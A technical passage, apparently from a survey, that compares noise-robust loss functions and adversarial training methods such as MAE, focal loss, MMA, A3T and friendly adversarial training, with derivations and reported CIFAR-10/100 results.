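The upper bound derived above, $2(1-p_y)$, is an older loss that researchers on label noise call the mean absolute error (MAE). It is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, where the label is written as a list of ten numbers with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The correct class contributes $1-p_y$ to the sum, and the wrong classes together contribute another $1-p_y$.

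Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, showed why it tolerates wrong labels. For any prediction, the MAE losses for all $K$ possible labels add up to $2K-2$. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the training labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. If $L$ is the loss under the correct label, the expected loss under the noisy one is

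$$(1-\eta)L+\frac{\eta}{K-1}(2K-2-L)=2\eta+\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)L$$

As long as $\eta<(K-1)/K$, which is 90% for ten classes, this is an increasing linear function of $L$. The network that minimises the loss on clean labels therefore also minimises it on noisy ones. Cross-entropy does not sum to a constant over the classes. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, both losses gave about 78% test accuracy with clean labels. With 60% label noise, MAE gave 53.3% and cross-entropy 30.8%.

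Ghosh and colleagues had warned that training with MAE would be slow because its gradient saturates. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) measured the slowdown on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. MAE reached at most 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% in seven. MAE's disadvantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, probably because of the gradients above. A new network spreads its probability roughly evenly, so with a hundred classes nearly every example starts near $p_y=0.01$, where MAE's gradient is close to zero. With ten classes, examples start near 0.1, where the gradient is about nine times larger.

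Zhang and Sabuncu explained the result differently. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the parameters divides the gradient of $p_y$ by $p_y$. MAE's does not, so in their words it "treats every sample equally". Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, objected that the gradient of $p_y$ itself varies between examples. With respect to the logits, MAE gives the most weight to examples near $p_y=0.5$. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) also finds that MAE emphasises examples with moderate margins, and the derivation above supports both papers.

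Wang, Hua and colleagues then trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels and measured how much of each part of the training set the network had fitted.

| Loss | Wrong labels fitted | Correct labels fitted | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.0% | 96.2% | 63.3% |
| MAE | 8.1% | 74.3% | 66.9% |
| IMAE | 6.5% | 93.1% | 81.5% |

The model trained with MAE avoided fitting most of the wrong labels but also failed to learn a quarter of the correct ones. The IMAE paper attributes this underfitting to weights that vary too little between examples, and its replacement loss, IMAE, scales each gradient so that its total size is $e^{Tp_y(1-p_y)}$. The small weight MAE gives to examples with very low probability may also contribute. An example at $p_y=0.01$ has about 1/25 of the weight of one at 0.5 under MAE, but about 1/7 under IMAE with $T=8$, the value plotted in the paper. IMAE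 thus also restores some of the missing gradient on these examples.

Some of MAE's apparent tolerance of noise may come from this failure to train. The theorem concerns the global minimum of the loss, which gradient descent may not reach. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) started MAE training from networks already trained for 500 epochs with cross-entropy on noisy labels, and found that they could overfit the wrong labels under MAE too.

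### Keeping part of cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu's remedy was the family of losses $(1-p_y^q)/q$, which approaches cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0 and equals $1-p_y$ at $q=1$. The gradient with respect to the true logit is $-p_y^q(1-p_y)$, so a larger $q$ gives relatively less weight to examples whose labels have low predicted probability.

Leng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *PolyLoss*, relate the two losses by a series instead:

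$$-\log p_y=(1-p_y)+\tfrac12(1-p_y)^2+\tfrac13(1-p_y)^3+\dots$$

$1-p_y$ is the first term in the series expansion of cross-entropy in powers of $1-p_y$. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the first few terms alone were a poor replacement for the full loss, and matching its accuracy required more than 600. The later terms matter most early in training, when $p_y$ is close to zero. Keeping the whole series and increasing only the coefficient of the first term raised accuracy slightly, from 76.3% to 76.7%.

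The difficulty also depends on softmax. Bondugula and colleagues note that $1-p_y$ is not convex in the logits. They tested a convex alternative, based on work by Mazuelas and colleagues, that keeps the randomised classifier's 0-1 loss but converts scores to probabilities differently. It reached 62.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, against 64.7% for cross-entropy. The network and training schedule differed from Zhang and Sabuncu's, but the small gap suggests that the randomised error rate is not inherently hard to minimise.

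### When the small gradient is an advantage

Neglecting labels with very low predicted probability can help if the network is already good. Fine-tuning a language model is a classification problem at every position in a text, with the next token (a word or part of a word) as the label. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes $-p_y$, which has the same gradient as $1-p_y$, as a recently popularised loss for such fine-tuning.

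*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared $-p_y$ with cross-entropy on tasks where the models' average probability for the training tokens differed before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with an average of 0.81 on mathematical texts. After fine-tuning, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 22.7% with cross-entropy and 36.5% with $-p_y$. Cross-entropy did better on puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters, where the starting probability was about 0.01. The two losses performed almost equally on medical questions, where it was about 0.50.

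A hard selection, which kept cross-entropy but dropped every token with a probability below 0.2, scored 38.2% on the same mathematics benchmarks. This was slightly higher than the soft version, but on three other models the hard selection scored slightly lower. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving the least likely tokens little or no weight.

An image-classification experiment provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Mixing between the Cross Entropy and the Expectation Loss Terms* (2021) followed the CIFAR-100 test images that a network misclassified at epoch 70. By epoch 90, the network correctly classified 38.5% of those with $p_y$ above 0.2, but only 3.4% of those below. The paper therefore suggests concentrating on errors near the decision boundary. But the network never trained on these images, so the results help identify which errors are likely to disappear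 but provide little evidence about whether extra weight on hard training images is wasted.

### Focal loss

As a multiplier on another loss, the same expression has nearly the opposite effect. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, were training a detector that checks about 100,000 candidate locations in each image, nearly all of them empty background. Each easy location adds little to the cross-entropy, but together they overwhelm the few that contain objects. The focal loss shrinks their contribution:

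$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

Focal loss is cross-entropy at $\gamma=0$, and at $\gamma=1$ its multiplier is the same expression as MART's soft weight, $1-p_y$. Lin and colleagues found that $\gamma=2$ worked best. At that value, an example with $p_y=0.9$ has a hundredth of its cross-entropy loss, while a misclassified example in their two-class setting keeps at least a quarter.

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) shows that the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times

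$$g(p_y)=(1-p_y)^{\gamma}-\gamma\,p_y(1-p_y)^{\gamma-1}\log p_y$$

The second term comes from differentiating the weight, and it is positive because the logarithm is negative. As $p_y$ increases from 0, $g$ first rises slightly above 1 and then falls to 0. With $\gamma=2$, the gradient with respect to the true logit is −1.06 at $p_y=0.01$, −0.30 at 0.5 and −0.000003 at 0.99. Focal loss keeps the full gradient on confident errors, which $1-p_y$ used alone as the loss almost removes, and reduces the gradient on confident correct predictions. Lin and colleagues describe it as playing the opposite role to a robust loss. In MART the weight multiplies a KL divergence instead of cross-entropy, so these figures do not apply directly.

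Focal loss also did better than online hard example mining, a hard selection method that builds each training batch from the locations with the highest loss and discards the rest. The best setting of hard example mining reached an average precision (the standard detection score) of 32.8, while focal loss used every location and reached 36.0. The exact formula mattered little. On a smaller network, focal loss scored 34.0, a differently shaped loss that also gives less weight to easy examples scored 33.8, and cross-entropy with a fixed weight for each class scored 31.1.

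## Training methods that select examples by a hard decision

Online hard example mining keeps or drops each candidate location according to its loss. Several adversarial training methods make a similar yes-or-no choice for each image, usually by checking whether the network classifies it correctly, and then apply a different loss or attack depending on the result. The choice itself supplies no gradient. The methods differ most in how they treat images that the network already misclassifies.

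### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues, whose soft logit margin appeared in the previous section, designed max-margin adversarial (MMA) training around the input margin, the length of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image:

$$d(x,y)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x+\delta)\neq y$$

An attacker limited to $\epsilon$ succeeds exactly when $d(x,y)\le\epsilon$, so adversarial risk is the share of inputs whose input margin is at most $\epsilon$. Standard adversarial training fixes $\epsilon$ in advance for every image. MMA tries to enlarge each image's margin directly, by minimising

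$$\sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-d(x_i,y_i)\}+\beta\sum_{j\in S^-}J(x_j,y_j)$$

Here $S^+$ contains the training images that the network classifies correctly, and $S^-$ contains the rest. $J$ is a classification loss on the clean image, such as cross-entropy, and $\beta$ balances the two sums. An image whose margin exceeds the threshold $d_{\max}$ adds nothing to the loss.

The first sum corresponds closely to boundary risk and the second to natural risk, so MMA keeps the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=y\}$ that TRADES dropped. The first sum is a valid surrogate for boundary risk if $d_{\max}>\epsilon$, because $(d_{\max}-d)/(d_{\max}-\epsilon)$ is at least 1 whenever $d\le\epsilon$, and the maximum with zero keeps the term nonnegative.

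The objective needs a separate loss for misclassified images because the margin $d$, like the 0-1 loss, has zero gradient on them. The shortest successful perturbation of such an image has length zero, so $d=0$. A slight change in the parameters almost always leaves the image misclassified and the margin at zero.

### Why lowering the loss at the boundary enlarges the margin

The margin of a correctly classified image has a useful gradient, but no formula gives the margin itself. It has to be found by a search whose constraint changes with the network's parameters.

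One dimension is enough to show how Ding and colleagues get around this. Let $L(\delta,\theta)$ be the logit margin with its sign reversed, measured after a perturbation of size $\delta$, so that the prediction is wrong once $L$ reaches zero. Suppose $L=-2+0.5\,\delta$, with $\delta$ in brightness levels. The curve crosses zero at $\delta^*=4$, which is the margin. If a parameter update lowers the whole curve by 0.5, the perturbation of size 4 no longer succeeds, and the crossing moves out to 5. In general, differentiating $L(\delta^*,\theta)=0$ gives

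$$\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}=-\frac{\partial L/\partial\theta}{\partial L/\partial\delta}\quad\text{at }\delta=\delta^*$$

The loss increases with $\delta$ at the crossing, so the denominator is positive. A step that lowers the loss at $\delta^*$ therefore increases the margin, so training can hold the shortest successful perturbation fixed and take an ordinary descent step on the loss at that point.

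With many pixels, the same relation holds if the functions are smooth and the shortest perturbation is unique. Common ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, are not smooth, so for them Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result, that some change of parameters both lowers the loss at $\delta^*$ and enlarges the margin.

The argument also exposes a weakness in attacking every image at the same $\epsilon$. If the margin is 4 and the attack goes to 8, an update can lower the loss at 8 while raising it at 4, which shrinks the margin. Ding and colleagues show that standard adversarial training with the logit-margin loss maximises a lower bound on the margin when $\epsilon$ is below the margin, but only an upper bound when $\epsilon$ is above it, and the upper bound can rise without the margin increasing. This is most likely to matter for images with small margins, whose margins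 most need to grow.

### The algorithm in practice

Finding the exact shortest perturbation is intractable, so MMA approximates it with an adapted PGD attack. For each minibatch, the program does the following:

1. It classifies the clean images and splits the batch into correct and misclassified ones.
2. For each correct image it runs PGD at the perturbation length stored from the previous visit.
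3. It keeps the direction that PGD found and adjusts the length by bisection, lengthening the perturbation if the prediction is still right and shortening it if the prediction is already wrong, until the loss crosses zero. It stores the new length.
4. It keeps the perturbed copy only if that length is below $d_{\max}$.
5. It takes one gradient step on

$$\sum_{\text{wrong}}\mathrm{CE}(x)+\tfrac13\sum_{\text{correct}}\mathrm{CE}(x)+\tfrac23\sum_{\text{correct},\;\|\delta^*\|<d_{\max}}\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta^*)$$

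where CE is cross-entropy with the true label. Only these cross-entropy terms are differentiable. The split, the stored lengths and the comparison with $d_{\max}$ enter as constants.

Cross-entropy replaces the logit margin for stability, because the margin's gradient jumps whenever the wrong class with the largest logit changes. The soft version $s(x)$ avoids this jump. It is never smaller than the margin and exceeds it by at most $\log(K-1)$, or 2.2 for ten classes, so the search stops at the real decision boundary or slightly before it. As the previous section showed, the gradient of cross-entropy is a positive multiple of the gradient of $s$, so the two gradients point in the same direction.

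Ding and colleagues added the clean term, with weight 1/3, because when they trained without it, the loss became very flat between the clean image and its perturbed copy, and PGD had trouble finding the boundary. Misclassified images receive the clean loss from both parts of the objective, so its total weight for them is $1/3+2/3=1$.

With these weights, the loss doesn't jump when an image crosses the decision boundary, apart from errors in the search, even though the program uses a hard decision. As a correctly classified image approaches the boundary, its perturbation shrinks to zero and the two weighted terms add up to the full clean loss, which is also the loss for a misclassified image. The loss does jump at $d_{\max}$. The search stops where $s=0$, so $p_y=1/2$ and the cross-entropy is $\log 2$, and a term worth about 0.46 disappears when the margin exceeds $d_{\max}$.

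Comparisons of methods often reduce MMA to one line. Altinisik and colleagues, for instance, list it as clean loss on misclassified images plus worst-case loss on correct ones:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}+\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\mathrm{CE}(x')\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=y\}$$

This has the right gate but describes a different method. It leaves out the separate perturbation length for each image, the threshold $d_{\max}$ and the clean term for correctly classified images. It would also make the loss jump from the clean value to the worst value in a fixed ball at the decision boundary.

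### What MMA achieved on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues tested each model against ten PGD runs from random starting points, plus adversarial examples that PGD had generated against 31 other models. An image counted as robust only if all 320 attacks failed. In the table, the number after "PGD" is the training $\epsilon$ and the number after "MMA" is $d_{\max}$, both in brightness levels. The last three columns give robust accuracy against attacks of three sizes.

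| Model | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 1.56 |
| PGD-16 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
| PGD-24 | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 | 9.69 |
| MMA-12 | 88.59 | 43.42 | 11.45 | 1.43 |
| MMA-32 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 | 4.77 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 52.92 | 18.23 | 3.57 |

MMA-32 and PGD-8 were nearly equal at 8/255, but MMA-32 did better against larger attacks. The choice of $d_{\max}$ mattered much less than the choice of $\epsilon$ in standard PGD training. MMA-32 learned a useful classifier with a threshold of 32, while PGD-24 failed to learn and scored about 10%, the level of guessing. Raising $\epsilon$ gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs allowed PGD-24 to reach 58.36% accuracy on clean examples and 41.13% under attacks of size 8/255. This fits the argument that an $\epsilon$ far above the margin helps little.

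At the usual perturbation size of 8/255, TRADES led by almost six points. Part of that lead may come from model size, since the published TRADES model is a WideResNet-34-10 and the MMA model is a smaller WideResNet-28-4. Altinisik and colleagues report that MMA-32 fell to 41.44% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for TRADES. MMA is now mainly of historical interest as a defence, although its treatment of the margin remains influential.

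Measurements of the margins themselves support the theory better. Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 random training images during training, measuring perturbations by Euclidean length ($\ell_2$). At the end, 37.8% had a margin below 0.05 under PGD training, compared with 20.4% under MMA. These shares include misclassified images, whose margin is zero. PGD training had also pushed some margins beyond its target of 2.5, so some of the training went to images that were already safe.

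MMA's success seems to conflict with the MART pilot experiment, in which leaving the misclassified images unperturbed drastically lowered robust accuracy. MMA also leaves them unperturbed, yet it slightly outperformed standard adversarial training under PGD-20 in Wang and colleagues' own comparison. One possible reason is that the pilot fixed its subset of misclassified images in advance, whereas MMA starts perturbing an image as soon as the network learns to classify it correctly.

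### A3T: attacking the predicted label

Altinisik and colleagues' objection to standard PGD, described earlier, is that it moves a misclassified image further from the decision boundary. Their method, Accuracy Aware Adversarial Training (A3T), reverses the direction of the attack for these images. Let $\hat y=h(x)$ be the label that the network predicts for the clean image. The attack maximises the loss for $\hat y$, and training then minimises the loss for the true label $y$ at the point the attack has found:

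$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}-\log p_{\hat y}(x+\delta),\qquad \min_\theta\;-\log p_y(x+\delta^*)$$

If the network classifies an image correctly, the class with the highest score, $\hat y$, equals the label $y$, and the method is the same as standard adversarial training. If it classifies a ship as an aeroplane, the attack lowers the aeroplane probability. The method needs no explicit if-statement, because choosing the highest-scoring class is already a hard decision. As in standard training, the gradient passes only through the cross-entropy at the perturbed point.

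For example, suppose a linear classifier predicts "positive" when $x_1+x_2>1$, and a positive example lies at $(0.2,\,0.3)$, on the wrong side of the boundary. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a standard attack moves it to $(0.1,\,0.2)$, where the sum is 0.3. The A3T attack moves it in the opposite direction to $(0.3,\,0.4)$, closer to the boundary, where the sum is 0.7. Altinisik and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers with two classes, the A3T point is never further from the boundary than the standard one.

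With ten classes the guarantee is weaker than it looks, because lowering the probability of "aeroplane" may raise the probability of "truck" instead of "ship". The changed image can then be just as far from the region where the network answers correctly.

Altinisik and colleagues compared A3T with their retrained MART on a WideResNet-34-10, using plain cross-entropy in both. The first row repeats the standard result given earlier.

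| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30 | 52.68 | 49.31 |
| MART with plain cross-entropy | 84.24 | 56.27 | 52.22 |
| A3T | 88.98 | 54.59 | 52.39 |

A3T had 4.7 points more clean accuracy than MART and 1.7 points less robust accuracy at its best. It scored 52.07% under AutoAttack. A3T+, which adds a separate perturbation size and softened labels for each image, reached 87.80% clean accuracy and 55.59% under AutoAttack. That is a good balance for this architecture, but all of the gain in robustness over plain A3T comes from the additions.

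The method also works on text. Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa on seven tasks, perturbing the vectors that represent the words. A3T had an average clean score of 81.2, compared with 77.6 for standard adversarial training, and an average score under attack of 40.3, compared with 38.8. Most of the clean difference comes from MRPC, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, on which A3T scored 88.9 and standard adversarial training scored 69.8.

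Robust accuracy still fell by 2.2 points between A3T's best epoch and its last. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that how training treats misclassified images is not the main cause of this late decline, known as robust overfitting. Their explanation for why attacks on misclassified images do harm may still hold for clean accuracy, which was higher with A3T than with standard training or MART.

### Friendly adversarial training: stopping the attack early

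MMA and A3T check the clean image once. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, instead check the perturbed image before every step of the attack. Their method, friendly adversarial training, looks for an input that the network gets wrong, but only slightly wrong:

$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}-\log p_y(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_k z_k(x')-z_y(x')\ge\rho$$

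The constraint requires the logit of some wrong class to exceed that of the true class by at least $\rho$. Among the points that satisfy it, the method selects the one with the lowest loss, whereas standard training selects the one with the highest. If the attacker cannot reach any misclassified point, the method also selects the point with the highest loss.

In practice PGD approximates this with an early stop. The attack takes at most $K$ steps, with a small allowance of $\tau$ steps from misclassified points. Before each step the program checks the prediction, and it stops the attack if the prediction is wrong and the allowance is used up. Training then minimises cross-entropy at the final point, and this is the only part with a gradient. Setting $\tau=K$ gives ordinary PGD.

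An image that the network already misclassifies stays unperturbed when the allowance $\tau$ is 0, as in MMA, and normally receives one attack step when $\tau$ is 1. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy rose as $\tau$ increased from 0 and levelled off at around 2, while clean accuracy kept falling. This agrees with the MART pilot, in which misclassified images needed a perturbation but a single-step attack was enough. The agreement is only suggestive, because raising $\tau$ also lengthens the attack on correctly classified images.

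Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit to less mixing between classes. A full attack can move an image deep into another class's region, so the network has to separate overlapping points. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of one of its later layers. The two classes overlapped heavily after a full PGD-20 attack but stayed mostly apart when the attack stopped at the first wrong prediction.

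They also prove an upper bound on adversarial risk. The 0-1 loss is 1 at every misclassified point, however far beyond the boundary the point lies. So if a surrogate is at least 1 on every error, its value at any misclassified point in the ball is at least the adversarial 0-1 loss, and using the point with the highest surrogate loss only loosens the bound. The stated bound also includes the clean loss, but the term for the perturbed input is sufficient by itself, and the basic algorithm trains on that term alone.

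Zhang, Xu and colleagues applied the early stop to standard training, TRADES and MART, and raised $\tau$ during training. The first three rows of the table are for a WideResNet-32-10 and the others are for a WideResNet-34-10. The number in brackets is the perturbation limit in training, and all tests used a limit of approximately 8/255.

| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
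| Standard | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Friendly (8/255) | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| Friendly (16/255) | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| Friendly TRADES (8/255) | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| Friendly TRADES (16/255) | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |
| MART | 83.62 | 58.24 | 53.67 |
| Friendly MART (8/255) | 86.40 | 57.89 | 52.28 |
| Friendly MART (16/255) | 84.39 | 59.13 | 52.85 |

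At the usual limit, stopping early raised clean accuracy by between 1.7 and 2.8 points and left PGD-20 accuracy almost unchanged. For MART, however, accuracy under CW fell by 1.4 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that a model can be made robust without losing any clean accuracy, but their best clean accuracy in the table, 89.34%, is well below the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues obtained by training on clean images only.

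Stopping PGD early also reduces the computation needed for training, because each attack step requires a backward pass through the network. The reduction is greatest at the start of training. As the network becomes more robust, PGD takes more steps to change its prediction, so the attacks grow stronger without a preset schedule.

Friendly MART combines a hard decision with MART's soft weighting. A hard test sets the length of the attack, and the weight $1-p_y(x)$ then scales the KL penalty.

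### Two images under each rule

The rules are easiest to compare on a linear classifier with two classes. The score is positive when the prediction is right, and the cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. An attack can move the score by at most 1.0, in four steps of 0.25. One image starts narrowly correct, with a score of +0.4, and another starts misclassified, with a score of −0.4. Each cell gives the score of the point used in training, followed by its loss.

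| Method | Image at +0.4 | Image at −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | −0.60 (1.04) | −1.40 (1.62) |
| MMA, perturbed copy or misclassified image | 0.00 (0.69) | −0.40 (0.91) |
| A3T | −0.60 (1.04) | +0.60 (0.44) |
| Friendly training, $\tau=0$ | −0.10 (0.74) | −0.40 (0.91) |
| Friendly training, $\tau=1$ | −0.35 (0.88) | −0.65 (1.07) |

A3T is the only method in the table that gives the misclassified image a lower loss than the correct one. Its attack moves the misclassified image across the decision boundary to the correct side, so the model trains on an easy example. MART instead keeps the full attack and adds a larger penalty for poorly classified images. In the experiments above, both methods improved on standard training under PGD-20, but only A3T also raised clean accuracy.

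The hard decision also makes A3T's loss discontinuous. An image at +0.01 ends at −0.99 with a loss of 1.31, while an image at −0.01 ends at +0.99 with a loss of 0.32, so the loss drops by about one when the network starts to misclassify the image. Gradient descent does not push the network toward such errors, because its updates on either side of the jump still favour the true label, but the training loss is a poor measure of progress.

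### Five outcomes of a one-step attack

The tests described so far have two outcomes, but *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts examples into five groups by comparing the predictions before and after the attack. The paper studies fast adversarial training, which saves time by replacing PGD with a single FGSM step.

| Case | Clean prediction | Prediction after the attack |
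|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Right | Right |
| 3 | Wrong | The same wrong class |
| 4 | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | Wrong | A different wrong class |

In terms of the indicators from the earlier sections, case 1 counts towards boundary risk, cases 3 to 5 make up natural risk, and the extra term in the MART objective counts cases 4 and 5. A perfect attack would never produce case 4, because it could always leave a misclassified image unchanged.

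Fast training does produce case 4, and in large numbers when it fails through catastrophic overfitting. The network suddenly becomes nearly immune to the one-step attack it trains on but loses almost all its robustness to PGD. Gui and colleagues saw this at epoch 91 when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Case 1 became rare, and they observed what they call label flipping, where the attack mostly changed the predictions on misclassified images to the correct class. The attack had stopped finding hard inputs, so the outer minimisation had no useful examples left to train on.

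Gui and colleagues then attacked only the correctly classified images, only the misclassified images, or all of them. Attacking only the correctly classified images made training more stable than attacking all of them but lowered robust accuracy, which again agrees with the MART pilot. Attacking only the misclassified images did much worse, which they take as a sign that misclassified images destabilise training. That is doubtful because this version also left most of the training set unattacked.

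A further experiment discarded attacked examples by their loss. Robust accuracy is under PGD with ten steps.

| Examples kept | Approximate number | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 43.25 | 1.23 |
| Loss below 5 | 49,800 | 44.09 | 1.43 |
| Loss below 4.5 | 49,500 | 44.27 | 43.71 |
| Loss below 3 | 31,000 | 33.21 | 33.21 |
| Loss above 0.5 | 40,000 | 43.79 | 4.77 |
| Loss above 1.5 | 25,000 | 50.93 | 50.83 |
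| Loss above 2 | 14,000 | 45.04 | 43.52 |

Dropping the roughly 1% of examples with a true-class probability below about 0.011 prevented the collapse. Dropping the easier half and keeping the very hardest examples also prevented it and gave the best robust accuracy, although clean accuracy fell to about 80%. Neither the hardest nor the easiest examples can therefore be the sole cause of the collapse. Results can also be very sensitive to a hard cut-off. Moving it from 5 to 4.5 raised the final robust accuracy from 1.43% to 43.71%.

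Gui and colleagues' own method, ETA, discards nothing. It uses a soft weight and a hard decision together. The loss for one example includes a stability term that resembles MART's:

$$\lambda\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\,\tanh\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the network's output. The program then multiplies the whole loss by a constant $\eta_c<1$ if the network classifies the clean image correctly, and by 1 if it does not. This multiplier has no gradient, whereas the factor with $\tanh$ does. ETA also softens the labels over the course of training and starts each attack from a running average of earlier perturbations.

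The running average made the largest difference. Without any of the additions, robust accuracy was 41.70% at its best and 14.60% at the end of training, and the running average alone raised these to 53.82% and 53.70%. Adding only the soft-weighted term to the running average lowered the best accuracy to 51.00%, but adding both the soft-weighted term and the softened labels raised it to 56.85%. The hard multiplier, at $\eta_c=0.8$, then raised it to 57.63%.

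The effect of the hard multiplier grew as $\eta_c$ fell. At $\eta_c = 0.1$, robust accuracy under the same attack reached 62.53% and clean accuracy was 80.14%. Gui and colleagues report this sweep only for gradient-based attacks, so the last five points can't be counted as robustness until a test with AutoAttack rules out gradient masking. It is also puzzling that removing the $\tanh$ reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 17 points, since $\tanh(1-p_y)$ is at most 24% smaller than $1-p_y$.

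### Attacking only part of each batch

Recent hard selection methods mostly aim to save computation. They attack a fraction of each minibatch with PGD and train on the remaining images without perturbing them. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a quarter of the images. In their main version, the chance of selecting an image is proportional to

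$$\frac{1}{|z_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}z_k(x)|+c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. The decision for each image is still yes or no, but its probability varies smoothly with the logit margin. Because of the absolute value, an image that is barely wrong has the same chance as one that is barely right, and a confidently misclassified image has little chance of selection. The loss is cross-entropy on the attacked images plus a weighted cross-entropy on all the clean ones, and the selection probabilities receive no gradient.

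| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on every image | 78.73 | 38.02 |
| PGD on a random quarter | 71.28 | 30.23 |
| PGD on a quarter chosen by margin | 79.32 | 40.25 |
| PGD on a quarter chosen by gradient | 73.48 | 32.19 |

The gradient version favours images whose parameter gradient points in the same direction as the batch average. Choosing images by margin gave accuracy under attack ten points higher than choosing them at random, and also beat attacking every image. However, the full-PGD baseline is weak. Wang and colleagues' standard adversarial training reached 84.44% clean accuracy and 47.55% under PGD-20 with the same ResNet-18 architecture. Attacking a random quarter of the images also gave lower clean accuracy than attacking all of them, which is odd. The experiment is stronger evidence that the choice of images matters than that attacking a quarter of them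 is enough. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256, or 22% less time.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, object to choosing by margin, loss or entropy at all, because each of these describes the network at a single point. An image can have a large logit margin and still lie close to a place where the output changes abruptly. Their method, AGAT, makes a second version $\tilde x$ of each image by flipping, shifting or partly erasing it, and computes

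$$\frac{\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|_2}{\|x-\tilde x\|_2+\eta}$$

where $f$ gives the logits and $\eta$ is a small constant. The program attacks the images with the highest scores in the batch and trains on the others without perturbing them. The score ignores the label, so AGAT does not distinguish between an unstable correct prediction and an unstable wrong one.

Asante and colleagues prove that for any logit margin, however large, some classifier has that margin at a point and still changes arbitrarily fast nearby. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks. They also prove that the score never exceeds the network's greatest rate of change within a neighbourhood that contains the altered image. Flipping a photograph usually changes many pixels by far more than $8/255$, so this bound gives little information about the small ball that the attacker can use. The evidence for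 the score therefore comes from experiments. On four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AGAT attacked 20–30% of each batch and matched or exceeded the robust accuracy of the methods it was compared with, in less training time.

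## Soft weight or hard decision: what each gains and loses

MMA, A3T and friendly training differ from MART in their attacks and losses as well as their gates, so we can learn little about the gates from their scores. A cleaner comparison applies a hard gate and then a soft weight to the same term, MART's KL penalty, and keeps everything else fixed. We can derive the gradients by hand, and a few later experiments come close to this comparison.

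### The gradient under each gate

Write KL for $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x}))$ and $g$ for the hard gate $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}$. Away from the decision boundary, the two gradients are

$$\nabla(g\,\mathrm{KL})=g\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}$$

$$\nabla\big((1-p_y)\,\mathrm{KL}\big)=(1-p_y)\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}\,\nabla p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the true-class probability on the clean input. The hard gate exerts no pull of its own, which is why Wang and colleagues chose a soft weight. In a descent step, the second part of the soft gradient raises the clean true-class probability, and it pushes harder where the attack changes the prediction more.

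Because $\nabla p_y=p_y\nabla\log p_y$, the second part is the gradient of clean cross-entropy weighted by $\mathrm{KL}\cdot p_y$. MART therefore implicitly contains a version of the clean cross-entropy term in TRADES. With $\lambda=5$, the weight of this implicit term is 1.07 for image A from the MART section (a ship, correctly classified with a probability of 0.90) and 0.21 for image B (a ship at 0.30, misclassified as an aeroplane). TRADES gives every image a weight of 1. The implicit term is weakest on images that the network gets confidently wrong, which are the ones the gate is supposed to pick out.

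The first part of the gradient can pull the other way, because it also draws the clean prediction towards the attacked one. The derivative of KL with respect to the clean true logit is

$$p_y(x)\Big(\log\frac{p_y(x)}{p_y(\hat{x})}-\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

which is positive for both images. The next table gives the derivative of the whole penalty with respect to the ship logit on the clean image, again with $\lambda=5$. Where it is positive, a descent step lowers the ship logit.

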